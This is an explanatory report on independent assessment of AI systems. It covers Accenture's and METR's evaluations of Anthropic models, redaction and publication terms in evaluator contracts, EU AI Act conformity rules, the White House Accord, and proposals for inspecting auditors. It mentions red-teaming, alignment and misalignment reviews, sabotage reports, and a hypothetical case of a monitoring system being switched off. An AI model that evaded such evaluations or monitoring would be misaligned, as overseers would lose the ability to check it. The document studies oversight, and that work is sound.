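| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its work on AI | Committees of experts from national standards bodies | Certification bodies, consultants who prepare companies for the audit, and the standards bodies that sell the text |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the company's safeguards around it | AIUC, with outside contributors | AIUC, which sells insurance, and the firms that test and audit |
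| ForHumanity's schemes | How an organisation governs and tests particular AI systems | ForHumanity's contributors | Auditors who charge for checking systems against the criteria |

ForHumanity has no shareholders, but auditors may have helped to write criteria that they now charge clients to meet. Practitioners often know best what an auditor can realistically check, so excluding them would waste that knowledge. The buyer can ask whether the audit firm helped to write the criteria.

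### Accenture and Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting company Accenture would work inside Anthropic to evaluate its most advanced models. Faculty, an AI business that Accenture owns, leads the work. It will red-team new models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developer intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations.

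Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report their findings. It also pays for the work directly, although it thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or a government. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that neither source exists yet.

In December 2025, the two companies had already formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a part of Accenture that would sell and install systems based on Anthropic's Claude models. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on Claude. Anthropic said that tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would use its programming tool, Claude Code, making this its largest deployment. The companies also planned joint products for banks, healthcare and government, another to help corporate technology chiefs adopt Claude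 Code, and a jointly funded centre to design more.

Faculty is closely tied to the rest of Accenture. Accenture agreed to buy Faculty, which had about 400 staff, in January 2026, and Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, was to become Accenture's chief technology officer, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026).

Good arguments support the arrangement. Accenture sees how companies use AI every day, so its evaluators may think of failures that a research nonprofit would miss. It can also hire many more people than METR, which has a staff of about 35. It doesn't need Anthropic's money to survive. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture also has a reason to find serious flaws, because its clients would suffer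 from them.

Faculty might depend on the contract much more than Accenture does, since $200 million a year would be $500,000 for each of those 400 people. The joint business is a bigger problem, because a damning public report on Claude would make it harder for Accenture's sales teams to sell Claude. Accenture could protect its clients just as well by telling Anthropic about a flaw privately. Investors evidently thought the deal valuable, since Accenture's shares rose 7% in after-hours trading, according to Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026). That gives Accenture's managers another reason to keep the relationship friendly.

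Most of this isn't strictly self-review, because Accenture didn't build Claude. It would become self-review if Faculty had to judge how safely Claude works in a product that Accenture helped to design. But a US financial auditor couldn't enter a partnership like Accenture's. The auditor may buy a client's ordinary products, as Accenture does with Claude Code, but may not partner with the client to sell products. The partnership also conflicts with the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that an embedded evaluator have no other significant business with the company.

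In October, Anthropic listed Accenture among its evaluators in the same announcement that called for evaluators to be financially independent. Accenture meets that standard only if "independent" means that it could afford to lose Anthropic as a customer. It probably could, but that is a weaker test than having nothing to gain from a favourable report.

Accenture's findings could still be valuable, especially critical ones, since it has little reason to invent faults in a product it sells. Its favourable findings deserve about as much trust as those of any competent second party. Anthropic could strengthen them by letting METR, which takes no money from Anthropic, repeat part of Faculty's work. Accenture could help by publishing what Anthropic pays it for evaluation and for everything else, and by not tying the evaluators' bonuses to sales of Claude. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic and Accenture to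 partner in frontier AI models evaluation* (2026) reports that both companies plan similar work with other partners. If Accenture evaluates several competing developers, it will depend less on any one of them.

### Questions about a report or certificate

If the CV vendor sends the hospital a consultant's report or a certificate, the hospital should ask for the full document and put these questions to the vendor:

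- Which company, office and product does it cover? A certificate for the Leeds office may leave out a team elsewhere that trains the model.
- Which version of the tool did the assessor examine, with which settings, and what has the vendor changed since? For a management-system certificate, the answer may be that nobody examined the tool.
- What did the assessor test, what did it read, and what did it only hear from the vendor's staff? If it sampled records, how many did it inspect and who picked them?
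- What did the vendor leave out or refuse to show? For ISO/IEC 42001, the statement of applicability lists the controls that the vendor excluded.
- When does the certificate expire, when was the last yearly check, and which changes to the tool would require a new assessment sooner?
- What else has the assessor sold to the vendor in the past two years, and what is it hoping to sell next?

The hospital should also contact the body that issued the certificate, because a vendor may leave a suspended or expired one on its website.

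## What the published report must disclose

A hospital would need to ask the CV vendor fewer questions if the assessor's report included the answers. This table uses the CV tool as its example, but a report on an advanced AI model needs the same items.

| The report should state | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The claim | "No significant bias" means little without the limit the assessor used, such as a difference of 10 between the two counts of CV pairs |
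| The system version and settings | A result for version 4.2 with the hidden-text filter on may be wrong for version 4.3, or for a customer who switches the filter off |
| Access and time | "We found no working trick" is much weaker after two days with outputs only than after a month with the code |
| Methods | Another team needs the CVs, instructions and scoring rule to repeat the test |
| Failed or abandoned tests | If an assessor runs five tests and reports the three that the tool passed, the tool appears to have a perfect record |
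| Uncertainty | A difference of 8, give or take 1, is within the limit of 10. A difference of 8, give or take 5, may not be |
| Payment and other ties | A favourable report deserves a harder look if the vendor paid for it or offered the assessor a job |
| Redactions | Readers otherwise assume they have seen all the important evidence |
| Disagreements | If one of three auditors thought the tool was biased, the hospital should hear why. It should also hear the vendor's objections |
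| What nobody assessed | Readers may take a report that never mentions age to mean that the assessor found no problem with it |

A report can make several of these disclosures in one paragraph. For its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) disclosed that the work was unpaid, that METR wrote the first draft, and that Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved the final version. Anthropic supplied most of the evidence: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had 10 business days of access to run a few tests of its own. A reader can tell from this that METR was mostly interpreting the company's own figures. A list of Anthropic's edits would also have been useful.

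### Who decides what the assessor may publish

An assessor's contract may forbid some of the disclosures in the table. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 require assessors to get its written approval before publishing research. They also make the assessor's own work confidential, along with anything an unreleased model produces. An assessor who finds a flaw in an unreleased model therefore needs OpenAI's permission to describe it. One excerpt ends most of the confidentiality obligations after two years, but not those covering trade secrets.

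OpenAI says it checks drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular have all published work after such a check. But the excerpts don't limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing to approve a report, or give the assessor a right to reveal a refusal. If ten assessors examined a model, three reached unfavourable conclusions, and the company approved only the other seven reports, readers would see only favourable ones. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has done this, but readers of an approved report can't rule it out.

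Anthropic's terms with METR changed during 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and they made only minor changes after its feedback. Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic announced new terms under which it can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions.

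Under Apollo's 2026 agreement with OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

Apollo's agreement also allows it to publish information learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

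Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitoring system for a week in June. If Apollo can confirm this from logs, it can publish the finding, subject to redaction. If there are no logs, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. This rule keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of the report, and an attestation would make OpenAI answerable for the statement. But conversations with staff are most valuable when nobody kept a record, and in those cases OpenAI can keep the finding out of the report by refusing to attest. Readers who learn of a refusal can't tell whether the engineer was wrong, OpenAI couldn't find out, or the truth was embarrassing. Apollo could help by publishing how many attestations it requested and how many OpenAI refused.

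| Arrangement | What the company can do | What the assessor can tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, 2025 | Refuse written approval for a publication | Only what OpenAI approves |
| METR's October 2026 review for Anthropic | Veto the review or redact any part of it | METR disclosed both powers and said that Anthropic had used neither |
| METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic | Redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depend significantly on it |
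| Apollo with OpenAI, 2026 | Request redactions of confidential information, and decline to attest to what staff said | How redactions affect the conclusions, and that OpenAI declined an attestation |

A right to redact "non-public" information covers almost everything an assessor learns inside a company. METR's November assessment shows how much a company can remove under such a right.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research

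METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI doing the research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

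The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR divided the index's growth rate since October 2025 by its growth rate between March 2024 and October 2025. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, the ratio is 1.9.

| Estimate | Current pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
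| The same index, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR also warns that Anthropic's models are reaching the top scores on many of the benchmarks, and that scores on well-specified tasks may not reflect wider abilities.

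METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

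The report does well on several items in the disclosure table. METR disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR reached any conclusion on it. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that "most" of the METR staff who worked on the assessment endorsed the main estimate, so readers can see that support wasn't unanimous.

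### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could compare this with the private version, in which, Brinsa reports, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

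METR's criticism seems right. Both 1.2 and 1.97 are "not yet" 2, and a reader in August couldn't tell which was closer to Anthropic's estimate. But METR's later findings don't show that the public statement was false. The statement concerned the speed-up from AI, while METR's estimate of about 2 covers every cause. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone may still not have doubled the pace.

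METR could make this comparison only because it had access to the private report. An assessor with such access should always check whether the company's public wording gives the same impression as its private figures, since an accurate statement can still leave out what readers most need to know.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The withheld evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says this table and similar descriptions elsewhere in the report cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

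Readers can use the table to see which conclusions they can examine themselves, and a regulator can use it to see what to ask for. Without it, somebody who found the published evidence limited might conclude that METR had little other evidence.

However, the table can't show readers which way the hidden evidence points or how strong it is. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads METR as implying that the full case is stronger than the published one. That may be true, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't check whether METR chose the best one.

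Whether a report's conclusions depend on the redacted material matters more than how much was redacted. METR's Lucas Sato listed what was redacted from its 2025 report on GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances, some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said that none of these redactions had affected the conclusions. The redactions in the November assessment, by contrast, removed much of the argument.

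Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is that the information could speed up other AI developers. This is partly a safety argument, because if fast progress is dangerous, publishing a better training method could make the danger worse. It is also a commercial argument. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in what could be the largest such sale ever. Anthropic's reason is most convincing for details of algorithms, which a competitor could copy. It is less convincing for a forecast, which might reveal how fast Anthropic expects to improve but not how to match it. Outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions were of each kind.

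### How far confidence should fall

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, set out a standard for such reports six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that readers will usually have to trust that an assessor isn't lying, but shouldn't have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions. Published evidence lets outside scientists form their own views and discover which assessors are competent, and it lets companies learn from one another's safety work. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack came fairly close to this standard, although METR did not publish its prompts or code.

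Readers have less reason to trust a report when its evidence stays private. Suppose, as an invented example, that an assessor with good access reaches the right conclusion in 80 of 100 reports. If it publishes the evidence, other experts expose 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Of the 85 reports that remain, 5 are wrong, so a reader who relies on one of them has a 6% chance of being misled. If the evidence stays private and nobody can expose any mistakes, that chance is 20%.

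These numbers are only illustrative, and a report published yesterday has had little scrutiny even if all its evidence is public. But the example shows that hidden evidence shouldn't reduce readers' confidence to zero, because they can still consider how often the assessor has been right before.

Confidence should also fall by different amounts for different conclusions in the same report. The third conclusion here is as Mowshowitz summarises it.

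| METR's conclusion | What readers can examine | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast | The analysis of the index, including the lower estimates | Scores of unreleased models, and the hidden intermediate measures |
| AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration | METR's general reasoning and its stated doubts | How much AI contributed to each stage of training |
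| METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration | Very little | The analysis of bottlenecks |

A reader who ignored the redacted evidence for the first conclusion would still have a published range of 1.1 to 2.9, which isn't much wider than METR's own range of 1.3 to 3. The redactions therefore reduce precision only slightly, though they make it harder to judge whether 2 is the best central estimate. Confidence in the third conclusion should fall much further.

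There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement here. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the evidence apparently changed their minds. METR also criticised the redactions publicly, while acknowledging that doing so could affect its future access to companies.

Anthropic says it broadly agrees with the conclusions. Its agreement is useful because its staff have seen the hidden evidence. But it is weaker support than a company's agreement with bad news usually provides, since investors may like to hear that a company's products are improving twice as fast.

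### Showing the evidence to somebody

When evidence is too sensitive to publish, the company can show it to a regulator or legislature. On 27 November, the UK House of Commons committee that covers business and technology asked Anthropic for the full METR report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined on 4 December because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. White accepted that withholding the report makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

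The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day by asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence. Anthropic's stated reason is much weaker against that request, though a leak would still be possible. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to go further and subpoena the report, which would legally require Anthropic to hand it over.

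Politicians would need expert help to interpret the full report, since METR's own researchers remained uncertain after 11 weeks. A company's board could also read it, and has the power to act on it. For example, OpenAI's board committee will receive Transluce's unredacted findings. But board members have a duty to the company, so their approval would reassure the public less than an outside expert's.

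A second reader can check whether the public version is a fair summary of the private one. METR has done this for Anthropic's reports. In 2025, it saw the redacted and unredacted drafts of the company's sabotage report. In March 2026, it reviewed the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 and described the redactions (METR, 2026). In May, it revealed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" (METR, 2026).

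METR's November assessment needs a second reader of its own, preferably from outside METR's circle of funders and friends. In the invented example, a second reader who catches half of the assessor's mistakes would leave 10 wrong reports for every 80 right ones, which would raise the share of reports that are right from 80% to 89% without publishing any of the evidence. The second reader should publish a short statement covering whether the conclusions follow from the full evidence, whether the redactions make the public version misleading, and any points of disagreement.

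Anthropic could also agree to release the evidence later. Most trade secrets lose value as competitors catch up, and they do so faster now if METR is right about the pace of progress. OpenAI's two-year limit on some confidential information is a useful precedent, but the exception for trade secrets could cover much of what readers want. Two years is also a long wait for evidence about models that may be obsolete by then. A better contract would set a release date for each redaction, perhaps six months for a forecast and two years for a training method, and require the company to give a new reason for any extension. Readers could then see how often METR's judgement had been right in cases they couldn't check at the time.

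## Rules and oversight for assessors

A second reader can judge whether one report is sound, but only somebody with authority over assessors can judge their work year after year and stop the bad ones. The auditor who invented scores for New York's bias audits needed no licence, and the city had no list of approved auditors to remove them from. Most rules on AI assessment set out which companies must be assessed, but largely let those companies choose their assessors.

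| Rules | Who needs an assessment | Who does it | What the assessor sees | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk uses such as hiring | The maker of the product | Usually the maker itself | Everything the maker has | The maker has to fix the product before selling it |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories with the most capable models | The developer and, with exceptions, outside evaluators it appoints | "Adequate" access to the model | The developer has to reduce the risk before going ahead |
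| The European Commission's own evaluations | Any developer of a general-purpose model that the Commission decides to examine | The Commission or experts it appoints | What the Commission's decision specifies | Restrictions on the model, or a fine |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | A firm the platform hires | All relevant data and premises | The platform has a month to respond, and the Commission can investigate |
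| White House Accord | Six companies that signed it | An auditor or evaluator each company hires | Whatever the two agree | The company's own board has to see that staff fix the problem |
| California's and New York's laws on advanced AI | The largest developers | No outside assessor is compulsory | Up to the developer | No automatic penalty |

### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk AI. A vendor selling such software to a hospital in Dublin will therefore need a conformity assessment, a check before sale that the product meets the law's requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

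The requirement does not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that members approved a package of changes, known as the Digital Omnibus, in June 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

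Most of these assessments will be self-assessments. The law lists eight areas of high-risk use, and in seven of them, including employment, the maker assesses its own product, as the European Commission's *Article 43* page explains. (The Digital Omnibus amended this article, and the page still shows the older text, so a vendor should check the amended version.) The procedure has three steps:

1. The vendor verifies that its quality management system meets the law's requirements.
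2. It examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the tool complies.
3. It verifies that the way it designed the tool, and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale, match that documentation.

The vendor then signs a declaration and puts a CE mark on the product. A hospital could easily mistake the mark for an outsider's approval, even though nobody outside the vendor may have looked at the tool. The law requires the vendor to examine its data for possible bias, but it doesn't limit how much results can differ between women and men.

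The eighth area is biometrics, such as face recognition. Makers of these systems may also assess their own systems if they fully apply an official standard. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organisation that a government has approved to check products. They may usually choose which one.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while its notified body, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality system without detecting the fraud. TÜV announced its visits in advance, and the company hid the evidence. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. EU law now requires unannounced visits to makers of medical devices, and the same rule would help with AI.

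One practical reason for self-assessment is that there may be too few qualified outsiders to check every product. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, but must consider how well self-assessment works and how much capacity notified bodies have. National authorities can also demand a vendor's documents and data, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover (whichever is higher, for a large company), but only after somebody suspects a problem.

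The official standards meant to make the requirements precise are late. The Commission asked for them in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. According to the Parliament's timeline, the rest are still in development.

### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under separate rules. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how to do this. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign when it came out.

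Signatories commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model in addition to their own tests. A developer can do without outsiders if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found no one suitable. The code's example of such a search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A developer that finds no one must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

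The first exception depends heavily on the developer's judgement, since the developer compares the two models itself. A developer that underestimates what its new model can do might wrongly conclude that it needs no outside evaluator. The second exception is reasonable when there are few evaluators, but a developer that offers poor terms could get no applicants and then use the exception.

After release, signatories also give evaluators free access to the most capable version and to the one with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model is similarly safe. Signatories may not look at the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission, which helps keep private tests confidential.

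The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, is developing a scoring system to decide which evaluators are "qualified" and "independent". Experts from 19 organisations discussed its proposal in July 2026, according to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators would need to understand the risk in question, be skilled in testing for it, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

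Of the rules covered here, this comes closest to checking the assessors themselves, though the AI Office says its views may change. Embedded evaluators will be hard to score on operational independence, and the AI Office plans a workshop on them in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks who should grade these evaluators, on what grounds a developer may redact their reports, and how to count experience covered by confidentiality agreements. Without a way to count that experience, an assessor whose best work is confidential could score worse than one that has published many mediocre tests.

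### The Commission's own access to models

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to examine models itself. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate a model before release, restrict access to it, and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. A bad result is therefore much more expensive for a developer than under any voluntary scheme.

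Detailed rules for these evaluations entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. Under the final text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, a decision requesting access must specify the technical means, tools, components and time limit. It can also set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection. These minimums matter because a tester who needs 100,000 answers but can get only 1,000 a day would wait more than three months.

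According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, one of two disputed provisions in the March 2026 draft would have let the Commission require a developer to switch off any logging that could track the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Switching off the logs would keep the test questions private, but the developer might then fail to notice a thief using an evaluator's password. Keeping the logs with a third party, who opens them only after a suspected break-in, could solve both problems.

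The other provision referred to "all levels of access granted to employees". AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected that the standard would then vary between developers. It would, but the provision would also stop a company from giving the regulator less access than its own staff have. Anyone relying on either provision should check the final text first.

The industry association CCIA Europe (2026) said the draft needed "significant improvements". In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) welcomed the initiative on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI.

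The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). METR is about the same size, so a team of 36 can do serious work, but this one is responsible for every general-purpose model sold in the EU and will have to choose a few to examine. By October, incidents at AI labs had given the rules their first enforcement test (Euronews, 2026, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*).

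### What the audits of large platforms show

The Digital Services Act has required yearly audits since 2023, so it offers a preview of compulsory AI audits. Most platforms published their first reports in late November 2024. The auditors were mainly large accounting and consulting firms. EY audited Google's services, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Wikipedia used Holistic AI, a much smaller firm that specializes in AI, so the rules did not shut out small firms completely.

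Several reports gave a negative overall opinion, which a platform can get for failing a single obligation out of dozens. The findings on individual obligations are more informative but incomplete. Some auditors struggled to judge algorithms and also gave no conclusion on matters the Commission was already investigating, so readers had no independent view of the matters where they most needed one.

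The main criticism is that platforms choose and pay their auditors. The law forbids fees that depend on the result. It also bars an auditor that has sold the platform related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, and limits any auditor to ten years in a row. Auditors can still do a lot of other business with platforms and their owners. EY, for example, also audits the accounts of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Gujarat's three-year limit didn't prevent false reports, so a ten-year limit is unlikely to do much to prevent them.

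Critics also object to redactions. A platform may remove confidential information from the public version, along with anything that could help attackers or harm users, but it has to send the full report to the Commission and its national regulator and explain what it removed. This is clearly better than what happened with METR's November assessment, which Anthropic refused to show a parliamentary committee in full. Researchers and journalists still see only the public version.

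A platform has one month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. The Commission can fine it up to 6% of its global turnover for breaking the law. In December 2025 the Commission issued the first such fine, €120 million, to X for misleading "verified" badges, a poor public database of adverts, and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. It had set out these charges in July 2024, four months before the first audit reports appeared. The case therefore came from the Commission's own work, though the audits may help regulators in later cases.

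### The White House Accord

In the United States, the White House has relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now uses for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. (The December announcement lists Musk's company as SpaceX.) The accord asks for four layers of control:

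- controls on what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same thing
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that staff fix the problems

This resembles the three lines of defence in banks, with an outsider added. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legal duties, although it says laws might eventually follow. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

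The accord had no deadlines at first. In December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the 31st, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They also promised to have an internal safety team and a timetable for technical controls by then. They have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance by the same date.

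The auditors will therefore arrive up to a month before the standards they are supposed to check. Good auditors could use that month to object to weak standards. But they could also end up helping to write the standards they then assess companies against. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could hire one in December 2026, receive no report for two years, and still have kept this promise.

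The accord doesn't define an auditor's qualifications or independence, or say how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Anthropic, for instance, could name METR, which takes no money from the company, or Accenture, which sells products based on Claude. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of auditors' work. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from such rules, but the accord does leave auditors' qualifications and independence undefined.

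### State laws on advanced AI

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

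California's SB 53 does not require AI developers to use outside evaluators. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer fails to publish what the law requires, makes certain false statements about risk, or doesn't follow its own framework. A bad result from an outside evaluator does not itself lead to a penalty.

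New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. The act does not require outside audits either.

Disclosure still does some good. If Anthropic reports a month of outside testing and a competitor reports none, journalists and customers can ask the competitor why. But the laws don't define who counts as an outside evaluator, so a company could list a friendly consultant who had two days' access the same way it would list a team that had two months.

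### A public inspector of auditors

None of these rules provides for anyone to check an auditor's completed work for mistakes. In US finance, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), created after the Enron scandal, does this. It registers the firms that audit public companies, and inspects those that audit more than 100 such companies every year and the rest at least every three years. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the staff. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies. Most of its money comes from a levy on public companies rather than from the auditors it inspects.

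In 2023, inspectors concluded that in 46% of the financial audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. Inspectors deliberately pick risky audits, and insufficient evidence doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. Still, few people would have guessed such a figure from the auditors' own reports.

An inspector of AI auditors could work in the same way. Suppose a firm carries out 50 bias audits a year and invents the data in ten of them. An inspector who picks five at random and reruns the calculations has a 69% chance of catching at least one fake. After two years, the chance rises to about 90%. The inspector would need to judge only whether the auditor did what the report claims and whether the evidence supports the conclusion, not which method is best.

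The main objection to an inspectorate is that AI has too few good assessors to staff it as well. It would have to recruit from the firms it inspects or from AI companies, and its staff might hope to return. In financial auditing, former PCAOB employees who had joined KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and the firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. A small inspectorate that starts with audits of hiring tools, where the calculations are simple, would avoid the worst of the shortage.

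### Accreditation

Before an assessor starts work, an official accreditation body examines its staff, methods and independence, and then approves it for a particular kind of assessment. The AI Office's scoring system would do something similar for evaluators of general-purpose models. A hospital could use a public list of approved auditors straight away, while inspections might take years to produce a useful record.

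Accreditation can fix weak methods in place. To approve an assessor, the official body has to define good work, and AI testing changes much faster than official documents. New York wrote a calculation into its bias-audit rules in 2023, and auditors still have to use it even though it can hide large differences. A rule requiring "black-box testing with 300 attempts" would have seemed strict a few years ago but would miss most serious problems today. It is safer for the law to set aims, such as independence and enough evidence for the claim, and for an expert body to set methods in guidance that it updates every year.

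Cost is the other problem. If accreditation costs $100,000 a year, a firm with 100 clients can add $1,000 to each bill, but a university lab that does two assessments a year would need an extra $50,000 for each. The lab may be the only group that can test a tool in Kiswahili, or the only one willing to criticise a big company. Desai similarly warns that small developers may be unable to afford expensive assurance. Income-based fees and provisional approval for newcomers would help.

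### Licensed private verifiers

In 2019, Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets". The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private organisations to achieve them. Each AI company would have to choose one of these organisations, pay it and follow its rules. The government would withdraw the licence of any organisation that failed to achieve the outcomes.

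Under an early version of California's SB 813, the state would have licensed private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, and it would have given developers some protection in lawsuits over harm their AI caused. Licensed verifiers could pay higher salaries than a government and replace an outdated test within weeks.

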